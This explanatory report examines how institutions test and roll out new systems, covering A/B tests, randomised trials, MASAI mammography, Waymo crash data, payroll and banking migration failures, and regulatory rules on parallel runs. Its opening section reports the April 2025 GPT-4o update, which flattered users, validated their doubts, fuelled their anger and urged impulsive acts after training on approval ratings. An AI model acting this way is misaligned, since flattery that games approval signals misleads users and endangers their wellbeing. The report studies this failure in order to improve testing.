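In April 2025, OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on a small number of users, with good results, and then released it widely. Within days of the full release, OpenAI withdrew the update because the model had become sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

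OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. That night, engineers changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The rollback couldn't undo what people had already done on the model's advice.

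Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, a small trial on real users, people seemed to like the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, however, felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched the model despite their doubts because the other results were favourable, and later called this the wrong decision.

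A larger or longer A/B test might not have helped. OpenAI judged the test by measures such as thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. It had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, which it believes probably made the model more agreeable. The test therefore partly measured how well the model had learned to win approval. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes OpenAI's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

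A benefits agency could repeat this mistake by judging its rollout on claimants' satisfaction and the speed of decisions. A system that approved nearly everyone would do very well on both. OpenAI now plans to test for sycophancy before each release, and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results are good. The agency could similarly let an experienced caseworker's unease halt a stage while reviewers look at more claims.

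### Keeping the old process as a control group

In a randomised introduction, the institution chooses at random which claimants get the new system first. The others stay with the old process and serve as the control group. If the groups are large enough, they differ on average only in which system handled their claims, so a difference in outcomes is probably due to the system. Comparing results before and after a switch can be misleading, because the season, the economy or the law may have changed in the meantime.

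The agency can make this comparison without knowing the right decision on any claim. Suppose 5% of claimants under the old process use a homeless shelter within six months, and the agency wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 4%. It would need about 6,700 claimants in each group. A 10% stage would enrol them in a little over three weeks, but the agency would then have to wait six months for the outcomes.

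Outcomes of this kind don't show whether decisions were lawful. A system that approved everybody would probably reduce homelessness too, so reviewers would still have to check a random sample from both groups.

Randomising individual claims also works badly if the new system changes how a whole office operates. Caseworkers who use it for some claims may start to treat their other claims differently. The agency can randomise offices instead, but claims handled in the same office tend to have similar results, so it needs more claims to reach the same certainty.

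A stepped-wedge trial randomises the order in which offices switch to a new system. All offices start with the old process, and another group switches at each step until every office uses the new system.

| Offices | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Old | New | New | New | New |
| Group B | Old | Old | New | New | New |
| Group C | Old | Old | Old | New | New |
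| Group D | Old | Old | Old | Old | New |

This suits an institution that can train only a few offices at a time, but comparing the overall averages for the old and new systems would give the wrong answer. Suppose the new system raises the refusal rate by one percentage point, and a change in the law raises it by four points everywhere from month 3. Nine of the ten "New" entries in the table come after the change in the law, compared with three of the ten "Old" ones, so the new system would appear to add 3.4 points. Comparing offices within the same month gives the correct figure of one point.

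After the last step, no office uses the old process, and the agency may reach that step before anyone has analysed the results. It therefore needs a rule for pausing between steps. If the supplier updates the AI model in month 4, the later groups will have tested a different system from the earlier ones.

Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, consider conventional randomised trials ill-suited to clinical AI because they are slow and designed for treatments that stay the same. They recommend continuous monitoring, with rules for when a warning sign should trigger a formal trial. They also favour adaptive trials, which can change as results come in. Monitoring seems a reasonable way to decide when a trial is worth running, but it can't show on its own whether the AI caused a change in patients' health.

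### A randomised trial in breast cancer screening

Sweden's MASAI trial shows how much a randomised introduction can establish and how long it can take. Swedish screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray). Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this standard reading or one with AI support. After 19 exclusions, the AI group had 53,043 women and the control group 52,872, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

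In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains that one radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) summarises earlier results, which showed 44% less reading work and 29% more cancers detected.

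Finding more cancers at screening is good only if it prevents harm later. The main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers not detected at screening but diagnosed between rounds or within two years of the last round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

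| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial had a non-inferiority design, which tests whether a new method is better than the old one or acceptably close to it. The researchers allowed an interval cancer rate up to 20% higher in the AI group. The measured rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The upper end of that interval was just below the 20% limit, so the trial narrowly showed non-inferiority.

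ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the 12% as a reduction that AI achieved. The trial doesn't establish that. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, a difference that chance could easily produce. The firmer result is that radiologists did much less reading without a large rise in missed cancers.

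The improvement in sensitivity is statistically stronger, but it needs careful interpretation. The published figures imply that screening found about 76 more cancers in the AI group, while only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Without AI, some of the other additional cancers might have appeared after the two years, and some might never have caused harm. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) quotes the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez, who notes that the trial did not assess long-term outcomes.

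Miranda Gómez also points out that the trial took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists. The trial collected no data on race or ethnicity. A hospital can't assume the same results if it has different machines or less experienced staff, or if it reads each mammogram only once.

The final results came out almost five years after the first women joined. The software was Transpara version 1.7.0 (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). A hospital that buys a later version could run both versions on old mammograms whose outcomes it knows. This comparison would show whether the new version is at least as accurate, but not whether radiologists would use it in the same way.

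### When reviewers accept wrong suggestions

The MASAI results are for radiologists and software working together, so they include the effects of any over-reliance on the software. This over-reliance, known as automation bias, can lead people to accept a wrong suggestion that they would have rejected on their own evidence, or to overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it. For example, a radiologist might look less carefully at a mammogram with a low risk score, and a caseworker might skim a file that the AI system has marked as complete.

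Automation bias can cause harm even when the average result improves. The next table uses invented figures in which the AI system is wrong on 400 of the agency's 20,000 weekly claims.

| | Wrong decisions by caseworkers alone | Wrong decisions by caseworkers who see the AI's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| 19,600 claims the AI gets right | 560 | 98 |
| 400 claims the AI gets wrong | 40 | 240 |
| Total | 600 | 338 |

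The suggestions cut wrong decisions by almost half. They also lead caseworkers to make 200 more errors on the claims where the AI is wrong. An agency that looked only at the totals would miss this increase and might assume its caseworkers were catching most of the AI's mistakes when they were catching 40%.

To measure automation bias, the agency can randomly decide which caseworkers see the AI's suggestion immediately and which see it only after recording their own decision. Reviewers then establish the right answer for a sample of claims and compare the two groups on those the AI got wrong. Making everyone decide first would reduce the bias permanently but lose much of the time the system saves.

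An early stage of a rollout may understate how often errors go unnoticed. Caseworkers are likely to check a new tool carefully, and to check it less after a year in which it was nearly always right. Inagaki writes that errors by AI tools in probation work often go undetected. Recidiviz keeps its own reviewers working even after full release.

### Waymo's expansion from city to city

Without a randomised control group, an institution has to build a comparison from other records. Waymo has done this for its driverless taxis, which it introduced to the public one city at a time, in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024. According to Waymo's online safety data, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in those areas and Atlanta by June 2026.

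| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| With an airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| With a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The human rates come from police reports and mileage estimates for the same counties. Waymo excludes freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Because people don't report every crash, it also assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are missing from police records. Without that correction, Waymo's injury rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate.

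The advantage has lasted as the service has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier comparison by Waymo researchers, over 7.1 million miles, that found 80% fewer injury crashes. The reduction varies by type of crash. In the latest data, Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. These figures include crashes regardless of fault, whether the Waymo car hit another vehicle or was hit by one.

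The magazine *The Argument* defends the comparison in *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, but concedes that outside evaluators should do more of this work. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, published its own study in July 2026. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and reports 68% fewer crashes, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries, than human drivers had.

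The institute's researchers had to judge which minor incidents in the federal data a person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 driverless Waymo crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). If they had counted twice as many, Waymo's rate would still have been 37% lower, so the conclusion doesn't depend on a few borderline cases.

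The results varied by city. Waymo had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the institute had little data. Data is often scarce in the first months of a local rollout, when there are too few cases to confirm that earlier results hold in the new place. None of Waymo's large markets gets much snow, so the record can't show how the cars would cope with it.

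Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo responds with a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, led by the insurer Swiss Re. Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human drivers in recent car models, and 92% fewer than human drivers in all cars. The age of the cars therefore seems to explain little of the difference, though Waymo collaborated on that study too.

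Waymo's mileage is now close to the 275 million miles without a death that Kalra and Paddock calculated as the minimum for a claim about fatal crashes. But Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, and says it has not driven enough to detect a statistically significant difference in deaths. In The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, says about a billion miles are necessary.

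Waymo's figures also combine results from every version of its software. Dividing the miles into smaller groups would make the results less certain, as the company says, but pooling them can hide a recent fault. Waymo added about 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. If a faulty update had doubled the injury crash rate for one of those months, it would have caused about 11 more crashes, but the overall reduction would have dropped only from 82% to 81%. A benefits agency should therefore track the current version of its AI system separately.

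## Case reports of systems replaced with and without a parallel run

When a new payroll or banking system leaves thousands of people unpaid or locked out of their accounts, an official inquiry often follows. It can establish which tests managers planned, which they dropped, and what they knew on the day of the switch. Three such cases, from Queensland, Canada and Britain, involved conventional software, which applies written rules and doesn't learn from data, so they don't show how often an AI system makes mistakes. But the pressures that led managers to switch too early could easily affect a benefits agency introducing an AI system.

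### Queensland Health's payroll in 2010

On 14 March 2010, Queensland's public health service replaced LATTICE, a payroll system that it had used since 1997 and that the supplier no longer supported. The service paid about 78,000 people. According to the Queensland Audit Office's *Information systems governance and control* (2010), they worked under 13 awards (Australian legal rules on pay and conditions), which together with other agreements produced more than 24,000 combinations of pay rules.

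IBM, the main contractor, planned to adapt a system from the state's Department of Housing, which had about 1,300 employees and a single award. At Housing, pay runs had taken so long that they locked users out, many adjustments were still waiting when the system went live, and there was too little support afterwards. All of these problems recurred at Queensland Health, although IBM's contract had listed them as lessons to apply. The new system was also more than 18 months late, and the expected cost of IBM's contract rose from A$6.2 million to over A$24 million.

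The project did compare the two payrolls, but less thoroughly each time. In July 2009, it compared individual pay for a sample of 10% of employees. Those 7,800 people could have covered at most about a third of the 24,000 combinations of rules. Many changes to the software followed, and nobody compared individual pay again.

Two later comparisons used only average fortnightly totals. The Audit Office reports a discrepancy of A$1.2 million in the first and A$30,000 in the second, in February 2010. The second comparison left out casual staff and overtime, so its smaller discrepancy doesn't show that the software had improved. After the switch, casual staff reported significant problems with their rosters and pay.

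Comparing totals is a poor test of a payroll because errors can cancel out. If 5,000 people each receive A$500 too little and another 5,000 each receive A$500 too much, the total is right but 10,000 people have the wrong pay. A crude comparison can still reveal that something is wrong, as the A$1.2 million discrepancy shows, but a parallel run can also easily mislead, as the A$30,000 discrepancy shows. The A$30,000 figure came from the last comparison before the switch, although the Audit Office doesn't say that it reassured the project's board.

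SAP, which made part of the new software, had recommended comparing a full pay run on both systems. The board refused because of the size and complexity of the task. The state's inquiry report, *Queensland Health Payroll System Commission of Inquiry* (Chesterman, 2013), cites an expert witness, David Manfield, who found that the project had ruled out a full parallel test at the start and never reconsidered, even as defects accumulated.

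A full comparison would have been hard work. In the eight pay periods before the switch, staff had to redo about 20% of pays from the old system, LATTICE, to correct them. The project would therefore have had to compare the new system's output with the corrected pays rather than with LATTICE's first output.

### How Queensland changed its exit criteria

Future users also tested the system, a stage called user acceptance testing. The project planned 11 weeks for this, but it took more than 14 months. The system kept failing, so in July 2009 the board changed the definitions of severity, which turned some "major" defects into "minor" ones. The board also decided that the system could pass the fourth round with major defects, as long as it had no "show stopper" and there was a plan for managing the remaining defects. The Audit Office found that these changes did a lot to help the project pass.

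The tests covered about 60% of what the system was supposed to do. Brett Cowan, who ran them for an outside testing company, warned that the other 40% probably contained similar defects.

The department had relaxed an earlier requirement too. In late 2008, the Monday part of the pay run took over ten hours in tests, when the limit was six. A committee let the project continue because IBM had a plan to speed up the run. After the switch, overnight processing ran into the morning and slowed the system for staff trying to correct people's pay.

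Managers went ahead mainly because they feared that LATTICE would collapse and leave everybody unpaid. They also expected a delay to cost A$1 million a month, and the project's staff were exhausted. Manfield described the attitude as "Plan A or die". Chesterman accepted that LATTICE might fail, but concluded that the managers should have postponed the switch and arranged better support for the old system. Philip Hood told the inquiry that his team, which maintained LATTICE, would have kept it running if the new system had not gone live, though he couldn't rule out a serious failure.

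Jane Stewart, a senior official at the government's IT agency, considered the first pay run a success. It included no corrections to earlier pay periods, because there were no earlier periods on the new system. Corrections began with the second run, in April, and errors in passing data between the two parts of the software multiplied. Stewart's agency could finish the third run only after it brought in two specialists. A parallel run lasting a single fortnight might also have missed these problems, because it would have had no earlier periods to correct.

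Many employees received the wrong pay or none at all. By late May, the government had logged about 2,800 problems and resolved 1,800. In Stewart's view, the system didn't become stable until November 2011. Ross (2013), whose company had done the acceptance testing, quotes the inquiry's estimate of about A$1.2 billion in costs over the following eight years. The quoted passage doesn't separate the cost of the failure from the ordinary cost of running a payroll, so the figure probably overstates the damage.

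The Audit Office mainly blamed confusion among IBM, the health service and the government's IT agency about who was responsible. Chesterman held the project board primarily responsible for the decision to switch and rejected IBM's argument that its own testing had been adequate. The health service had already dismissed two senior managers.

### Canada's Phoenix payroll in 2016

Canada's federal government replaced a 40-year-old payroll system, which served 290,000 employees in 101 departments and agencies, with a new one called Phoenix. The Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) traces the trouble to 2012, when IBM said that Phoenix would cost C$274 million and the approved budget was C$155 million. Rather than ask for more money, the executives in charge removed or postponed more than 100 functions, including back pay, left some functions untested,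 and cut the time between the two waves of the rollout from seven months to two.

The executives had planned to pilot Phoenix in one department. In June 2015, they cancelled the pilot because Phoenix had major defects and was unstable, and because rescheduling would have delayed the launch. They kept the launch date even though preparing for the pilot had already exposed these problems.

The other tests were incomplete as well. Of 111 planned functions the auditors reviewed, 30 were missing when departments started using Phoenix. About a fifth of the other 81 had failed their tests, and nobody had retested them.

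On 11 February 2016, the consulting firm Gartner advised the government to start with a few departments that had simple pay needs and to run the old system in parallel in case anything went wrong. The auditors found that the executives didn't consider this advice. The first 34 departments switched on 24 February.

Officials had already said they would not wait because there was too little money and too few pay advisers to keep the old payroll running, they would have to request more funding, and the next chance to switch might be a long way off. The government had largely caused the shortage of advisers itself. It had planned to eliminate about 1,200 positions and replace them with 550 at a new centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick, and many experienced advisers did not move there. Before the change, each adviser had handled 184 employees' files. The government expected each adviser to handle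 200 at the new centre and 400 with Phoenix, but by July 2015 the centre's advisers could manage only about 150 each.

Pay requests were therefore piling up before Phoenix started, and the software did not cause all of the later harm. The auditors found errors in the pay of about 30% of employees on 6 April 2016 and 51% on 19 April 2017. By June 2017, uncorrected overpayments and underpayments came to more than C$520 million.

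The first of those dates falls between the two waves of the rollout, yet the second wave, covering 67 departments, still went ahead on 21 April 2016. The auditors calculated the 30% figure afterwards, so the executives may not have known it, but a very small check would have been enough to warn them. If 30% of payslips are wrong, a random sample of ten has a 97% chance of including at least one error. A staged rollout gives little protection if nobody measures the error rate before starting the next stage.

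The Auditor General called the project "an incomprehensible failure of project management and oversight". The department's most senior official got all his information about the project from the executives running it, who told him that everything was ready. They also listed other departments as ready in their progress reports, although those departments had warned in their own checklists that hundreds of employees might be paid incorrectly or not at all.

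The government is now preparing to replace Phoenix with a system called Dayforce. Canadian HR Reporter's *From Phoenix to Dayforce* reports a newer warning from the Auditor General that the government has been slow to simplify its pay rules. It has not agreed simpler rules with the unions, so it is adding custom software to Dayforce to avoid delay. That software will need especially careful testing because other employers' experience with Dayforce won't cover it. Phoenix's payslips would also be a poor standard for checking Dayforce's results if they still contain nearly as many errors as they did in 2017.

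### The TSB migration of April 2018

TSB, a British bank, moved about five million customers from the computer systems of its former owner, Lloyds, to a version of the platform used by its new owner, the Spanish bank Sabadell. Computer Weekly puts the expected saving at £160 million a year. A Sabadell subsidiary, SABIS, built and operated the new platform. ITPro's *TSB’s IT disaster pinned on ‘big bang’ approach to migration* reports that the work involved more than 70 suppliers and 1,400 people.

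TSB's main migration ran over the weekend of 20–22 April 2018. Afterwards, up to 1.9 million customers couldn't bank online, some for several weeks, according to BBC News' *TSB lacked common sense before IT meltdown, says report*. *TSB board lacked common sense before IT meltdown* puts the total cost at £330 million, including compensation and losses to fraudsters who exploited the confusion.

TSB and its critics disagree about whether this was a direct changeover. TSB says it migrated in stages, first moving systems such as cash machines, card payments and the mobile app, and then internal systems. *Final notice from PRA to TSB Bank*, issued by the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the bank's two regulators, describes "a predominantly single migration event". Both descriptions can be accurate, because the bank moved some functions early but most of its customers together. The early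 stages therefore couldn't show whether the platform would cope with all of them.

TSB commissioned a review from the law firm Slaughter and May (2019). According to Computer Weekly, the review concluded that the platform wasn't ready for all of the bank's customers and that SABIS wasn't ready to run it. Tech Monitor adds that there was no separate environment for performance tests. Engineers ran the tests on equipment that was already supporting live services, and had to limit them to protect those services.

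The platform had two data centres. In Scottish Financial Review's *TSB and parent Sabadell mauled by IT crash report* (2019), a former board member says that, if the review is right, SABIS tested only one of them and the board never knew. According to BBC News, TSB accepted that tests on "both systems", apparently the two data centres, might have revealed the problems before customers encountered them. TSB's chairman said that the review didn't give the full picture.

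Regulators fined TSB about £48 million, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Following a joint investigation the PRA and FCA have fined TSB Bank*. According to Freshfields, another law firm, the Prudential Regulation Authority also found that the bank's chief information officer did not supervise the outside suppliers adequately, keep the plans under review, or make sure that the board understood the risks.

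Comparing customers' balances on the old and new platforms would probably not have prevented this failure. Online and mobile banking reportedly became unstable under the full load, which can happen even when a platform calculates every balance correctly. TSB needed either to test both data centres at full load or to move customers in groups. With 1% of its customers, or 50,000 people, on the new platform, the bank could have found many operating faults while the other 99% banked as usual, although this would not have tested the full load.

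### Replacing a judgement and replacing a program

Written rules determine the correct output of a payroll system, so an institution can compare a new system with the old one payslip by payslip. Michigan's unemployment fraud system, introduced in 2013, by contrast automated the judgement of whether a claimant had lied. No older program could check that judgement, and a mismatch between a claimant's records and an employer's doesn't establish that the claimant intended to deceive.

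Michigan could still have tested the system in shadow deployment and had investigators examine a random sample of its accusations. Magesh and colleagues describe false accusations that affected more than 20,000 people, and a small sample can reveal faults on that scale. If half of a system's accusations were false, ten random cases would include at least one false accusation 99.9% of the time, and about five on average. To avoid automation bias, the investigators would need to work from the original evidence.

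Using AI to rewrite an old program in a modern language is closer to the payroll case. Many banks and governments still depend on programs in COBOL, a language from 1959 that few young programmers learn. If an AI model translates such a program, the old version can serve as the comparison:

1. Engineers save real inputs to the old program, along with the outputs it produced.
2. They run the same inputs through the new program.
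3. They investigate every difference, down to the last cent.
4. They then run the new program in shadow deployment.

Comparing payslips takes much less work than comparing decisions on benefit claims, because nobody has to enter a case twice or decide which letter is better written. For a payroll of 78,000 people paid every fortnight, a year of records would give about two million payslips to compare. The finished program also normally gives the same answer to the same input, unlike a language model that decides each case itself, so evidence from past inputs is more likely to hold in use.

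Two million matching payslips would still leave some combinations of pay rules untested. There are 24,000 combinations, each applying to about three people on average, and some apply to nobody in a given year. Engineers would have to write extra test cases for the untested ones. If the AI model that translated the program also writes the tests, the tests may repeat its mistakes about the old code, so the expected results should come from running the old program.

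Matching the old program also preserves its mistakes. This is useful at first, because every difference then indicates a fault in the translation. If engineers correct old errors while translating, they can't easily tell whether a difference is a correction or a new fault, so it is simpler to reproduce the old behaviour first and correct it later.

Queensland's experience also shows that a perfect translation of the old system's code would miss the work staff did outside it. The project assumed it was replacing LATTICE "like for like", but payroll staff had been using workarounds and separate systems to get people's pay right. A new program that matched LATTICE exactly would have needed the same staff to keep making the same corrections.

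### What a parallel run would have changed

Whether a parallel run would have prevented all the harm described in the three inquiries depends on which faults it would have exposed and on whether the old system could have kept running.

| Case | Would comparing results have exposed the faults? | Could the old system have continued? |
|---|---|---|
| Queensland Health | Many of the wrong payments, if the comparison included casual staff and at least two pay periods. Slow processing would appear only under a full workload | Probably, with some risk of failure |
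| Phoenix | Missing functions and wrong calculations, but not the shortage of advisers | Only with more money and more advisers |
| TSB | Probably not, since the platform failed under load | Yes, on Lloyds' systems, until customers moved |

More information might not have changed the decisions. In Queensland, managers went ahead despite Cowan's warning. In Canada, the executives knew about major defects when they cancelled the pilot. Managers who redefine a "major" defect to pass one test can also redefine it when they judge the results of a parallel run.

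The stronger argument for parallel running in these cases is that the old system would have kept paying people while the new one was still faulty. A comparison that exposed thousands of errors would then have embarrassed the people running the project, but it wouldn't have left anyone short of money. An institution has to start paying for this protection well before the switch. Canada had already given up much of its old payroll workforce by the time Gartner recommended running both systems.

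### Why failed projects make weak statistics

All three projects were in trouble before they switched systems. Queensland's was late and over budget, Phoenix's budget was far below its quoted cost, and TSB had missed its end-of-2017 target. Managers of a late project have more reason to cut testing, and the problems that made it late can also make it fail. Skipping a parallel run may therefore be a result of a project's trouble as well as a cause.

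The next table uses invented figures for 1,000 replacements. In this example, parallel running has no effect on the chance of failure. Projects in trouble fail 30% of the time and sound ones 2.5%, whether or not they run the old system alongside the new one.

| | In trouble | Sound | All projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped the parallel run | 48 of 160 failed | 4 of 160 failed | 52 of 320 failed (16%) |
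| Kept the parallel run | 12 of 40 failed | 16 of 640 failed | 28 of 680 failed (4%) |

Projects that skipped the parallel run failed four times as often, but only because more of them were already in trouble. If institutions instead reserve parallel runs for their most dangerous replacements, parallel running will look less effective than it is.

Official inquiries add a second bias because they mostly examine failures. In the invented example, 52 of the 80 failed projects, or 65%, had skipped the parallel run. Readers can't interpret that figure without knowing how many successful projects also skipped it.

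Failure also seems to be common among projects of this kind. Queensland's payroll was part of a wider effort to centralise government services, and Chesterman cites a 2011 review of a similar scheme in Western Australia, which had cost A$401 million and saved very little. The review found no fully successful example in Australia's public sector. If nearly all such projects disappoint, the lack of a parallel run explains only part of any one failure.

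The inquiries are better evidence of how particular faults got through than of how much parallel running reduces the overall chance of failure. The A$30,000 comparison in Queensland could not have detected errors in casual workers' pay, because it left casual workers out. That conclusion doesn't depend on how many other projects succeeded. To estimate the overall effect, someone would have to list replacements before their outcomes were known, note how late and over budget each one was, and then compare projects in similar difficulty that did and did not keep the old system running.

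## Deciding when to end the parallel run

Queensland's managers could loosen their exit criteria because they had written them themselves. Outside rules are harder to loosen, but few exist. The most explicit one covers the models that the largest American banks use to calculate how much capital they need.

### A year of double calculation at banks

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners and absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Riskier loans require more of it. Regulators publish standard formulas for measuring the risk, and the largest banks must also measure it with their own models. A bank can hold less capital if its model makes its loans look safe, so regulators want to watch the model for a while before its results affect how much capital the bank must hold.

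eCFR's *§ 3.121 Qualification process* sets out the procedure for national banks. The bank's board first approves a written plan with measurable milestones and a budget. The bank sends the plan to its regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), at least 60 days before the parallel run starts. The run lasts at least four consecutive calendar quarters. Each quarter, the bank reports its capital ratios under both methods, but only the standard formulas determine how much capital it must hold. It has to meet the OCC's conditions for models throughout, so a failed quarter presumably restarts the count. The OCC then decides whether the bank may switch and sets the date.

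Someone outside the project decides when this shadow deployment ends. A full year covers every season once, but it may not include a recession, when loan losses matter most. The rule sets no maximum error rate, so the OCC has to judge what counts as satisfactory.

The requirement was still in the code in June 2026, but it may not last. In March, regulators proposed a single set of standard methods for banks with at least $700 billion in assets, which would eliminate the approaches that rely on internal models, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). Comments were due by 18 June, and final rules are likely later in the year, according to Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026). The Federal Reserve's conditions for internal models, in eCFR's *§ 217.122 Qualification requirements*, were still in the code on 11 August.

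Another law firm, Sullivan & Cromwell, quotes the Comptroller, Jonathan Gould, who wants to end the need to calculate risk "using multiple methodologies in parallel". He objects to a permanent double calculation, which is different from a trial before a switch. If regulators abolish the models, the parallel run will end too, whether or not it was useful.

### Model guidance that dropped the comparison

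In 2011, American regulators issued a second set of rules that covered a much wider range of bank models. The Federal Reserve's version was known as SR 11-7. The copy published by the OCC (2011) recommends "parallel outcomes analysis" when a bank adjusts a model, which means testing the forecasts of both the original and the adjusted model against what later happened. If the adjusted model doesn't do better, it probably needs further changes, or a complete redesign, before it replaces the original.

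Comparing a model's predictions with actual outcomes is a better test than checking whether two models agree, because outcomes can expose errors that both models share. The 2011 guidance warned banks that a close match with a second model could give them "a false degree of comfort". In lending, though, the test covers only people who got a loan, because lenders can't observe whether rejected applicants would have repaid one (the selective labels problem).

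On 17 April 2026, the regulators replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) still recommends comparing a model's output with real outcomes, but it omits the 2011 passage on parallel outcomes analysis. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists that passage among several detailed discussions that the regulators removed. Banks had complained that examiners applied the old guidance more rigidly than intended. Under the new guidance, supervisors will not criticize a bank for ignoring it, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices.

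The regulators also changed their approach to independence. The 2011 guidance called for the people who check a model to have explicit authority to challenge its developers, and for them to report to somebody influential enough to get problems fixed. The 2026 guidance still calls for enough independence to stay objective, but its test of a review is rigour rather than the reviewers' position in the organisation. Canada's Phoenix payroll project is a reason to doubt that rigour and position are so separate, because the project's executives controlled what their most senior official heard about it.

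The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because the regulators consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank that replaces its credit-scoring formula with another statistical model can therefore consult federal guidance, but a bank that uses a language model for the same job has to work out suitable checks from its general risk controls. The regulators plan to ask banks how they use AI, according to OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), and more specific guidance may follow.

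### Rules on high-impact AI

Governments have also written rules for AI in public services, mostly about process. Under *Statement 36* of the Australian standard, agencies should plan rollout and rollback to limit damage to data. They should run health checks on the new deployment before sending it any cases, then shift traffic to it gradually from the old one. A health check shows only that a service is running and responding, so a benefits system that wrongly refused every self-employed claimant would pass.

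The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21 (2025) requires US federal agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, assess its effects and monitor it afterwards. It doesn't set a duration for testing or an acceptable error rate, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive the requirements in some circumstances. It doesn't cover state agencies, such as a state unemployment office.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classes systems that decide who is eligible for public benefits as high-risk, though its duties for such systems don't yet apply. Developers will have to test these systems against measures and probability thresholds fixed in advance, but they can choose the limit on errors themselves. The Act limits tests on real cases before a system goes on the market to six months, with a possible extension of six more. This limit is presumably meant to protect the people in the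 test, but it could end a test before a rare fault appears.

| Rule | Duration | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| US bank capital models | At least four consecutive quarters | None |
| US bank model guidance, 2011 (rescinded) | None | New version should beat the old one |
| US bank model guidance, 2026 | None | None |
| US food-benefit (SNAP) systems | Live pilot, usually three months or more | Payment accuracy comparable to the old system's |
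| Australian AI standard | None | None, but the agency defines critical failures in advance |
| US federal memorandum on AI, 2025 | None | None |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | At most six months for real-world tests, extendable by six | Developer sets thresholds in advance |

None of these rules sets a maximum error rate for an AI system's decisions. Aviation has such limits for equipment failures, but no regulator in the table has tried to produce one for benefit claims or loans. An institution that wants a firm standard has to write its own.

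### What institutions do in practice

Financial firms seem quicker to adopt AI than to let it decide alone. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority, 2024) found that 75% of surveyed firms used AI, but only 2% of the uses involved fully autonomous decisions. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found similar caution among teams that run AI agents. In 68% of cases, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% of teams relied mainly on people to evaluate its work. AI agents have improved a lot since both surveys, so these limits may have loosened. Neither survey measured how long institutions ran old and new systems side by side, or what persuaded them to stop.

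More public information is available about medical devices, but it is not encouraging. Abulibdeh and colleagues at the University of Toronto searched trial registries and medical journals for studies of the 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by 5 December 2025. HealthDay (2026) reports that they could link only 2.5% of the devices, or about 34, to a registered prospective trial. Twelve studies had posted results, and three had measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

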